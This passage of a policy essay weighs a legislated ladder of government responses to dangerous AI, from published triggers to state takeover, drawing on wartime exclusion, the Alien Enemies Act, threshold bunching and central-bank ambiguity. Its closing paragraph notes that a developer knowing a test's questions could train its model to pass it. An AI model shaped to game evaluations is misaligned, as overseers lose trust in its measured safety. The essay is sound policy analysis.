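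But Jackson was attacking a court's approval of an improvised order. General John DeWitt had devised the exclusion himself, and no Act of Congress set out his steps or gave the people he removed a hearing. Justice Frank Murphy, who also dissented, rejected the excuse that there had been no time for hearings. The first exclusion order came nearly four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and British tribunals had taken six months to examine about 74,000 German and Austrian residents and free some 64,000 of them from all special restrictions. A ladder that required hearings would have supported Murphy's argument.

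The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 is a better example for the critics, because Congress did pass it in advance, when it feared a war with France. The Act lets a president detain or deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". In March 2025 President Trump invoked it against Venezuelans he accused of belonging to a gang, although the United States was not at war with Venezuela. An expiry date on the upper rungs would make such a late and unexpected use less likely, but only if Congress let them expire, which it has seldom done with the Defense Production Act.

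A ladder might also make takeovers seem normal. Thierer of the R Street Institute observes that the range of acceptable opinion on AI policy has already moved several times, and that the Trump administration acquired direct stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within about a year. But all of this happened without a ladder. The Cairo Review traces the public debate about takeovers to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which was improvised throughout. Listing a takeover as the last of eight steps could make it look like ordinary policy, or it could remind people how extreme it is. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with a survey that describes the same seizure to everyone but tells only half of them that a statute provides for it.

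### Triggers that people can see coming

People adjust to a threshold once they know where it is. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusually large number of French firms have 49. AI developers might also stay just below a threshold, or rush to release a model before a new rung took effect and test it less carefully. Officials, too, could treat every model below the threshold as acceptable and wait while an obvious danger grew.

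Leaving the trigger unwritten does not remove the problem, because a developer that expects a crackdown at some unknown date also has a reason to hurry. The extent to which published triggers distort behaviour should soon be measurable. If the effect is large, training runs should cluster just under the states' compute threshold, and releases should surge shortly before the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

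False assurance is harder to detect. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for pandemic preparedness, and both then had more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them. Voters who knew that Congress had passed an AI ladder might likewise stop asking whether anyone could carry it out. The usual remedy is to test the arrangements, preferably without warning, and publish the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain first had outsiders or internal critics challenge its national capabilities assessment in 2026, so even governments that plan seriously have been slow to do this.

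### The case for saying less

Some governments deliberately avoid saying what they will do in a crisis. In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot urged the Bank of England to announce in advance that in a panic it would lend freely, at a high rate, to anyone with good security. Many later central bankers preferred not to say which banks they would rescue, a policy they called "constructive ambiguity", because a bank that is sure of a rescue can gamble with other people's money. An AI developer that knew the state would take over its dangerous models and pay compensation might be careless in the same way.

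Deterrence offers a second precedent for vagueness. The United States has long declined to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, which leaves China unsure whether it could safely invade and Taiwan unsure whether it could safely declare independence. Vagueness also saves a government from the embarrassment of not carrying out a threat. President Obama said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line", and critics have faulted him ever since for not striking when the Syrian government crossed it.

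Whether vagueness deters a developer depends on how firmly it expects the state to act. Suppose a developer can stop at any level of capability from 8 to 12. Each additional point earns it 1, and a halt costs it 5. The state either publishes a threshold of 10 or sets a secret one that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 to 12.

| What the developer expects if it crosses | Published threshold | Secret threshold |
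|---|---|---|
| A certain halt | Stops at 10 | Stops at 8 |
| An even chance of a halt | Stops at 10 | Goes to 12 |

With a secret threshold, each extra point adds 25% to the chance that the developer has crossed it. If a halt is certain to follow, the developer loses 1.25 on average, more than the 1 it gains, so it stops at once. If the state enforces its threshold only half the time, the average loss falls to 0.625 and the developer keeps going. A published threshold holds up better when enforcement is doubtful, because the whole risk comes at a single point. Even if the state enforces it only half the time, a developer going from 10 to 12 would gain 2 and lose 2.5 on average. Secrecy therefore suits a government with a reputation for acting, while one known for holding back would do better to publish its threshold.

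Ambiguity also does harm when people rely on the state. After the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, many investors expected it to save Lehman Brothers too, and the panic in September was worse because it didn't. Ambiguity is even less useful for a promise of restraint, because a developer that can't tell how far the state will go has a reason to conceal its results, as in the reporting game.

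But a government can publish most of a policy and keep part of it secret. The US tax authority publishes tax rates but not the formula it uses to choose which returns to audit. Under an AI law, the government could similarly publish each trigger, the pass mark and the heaviest response allowed, and keep only the test questions secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass the test.
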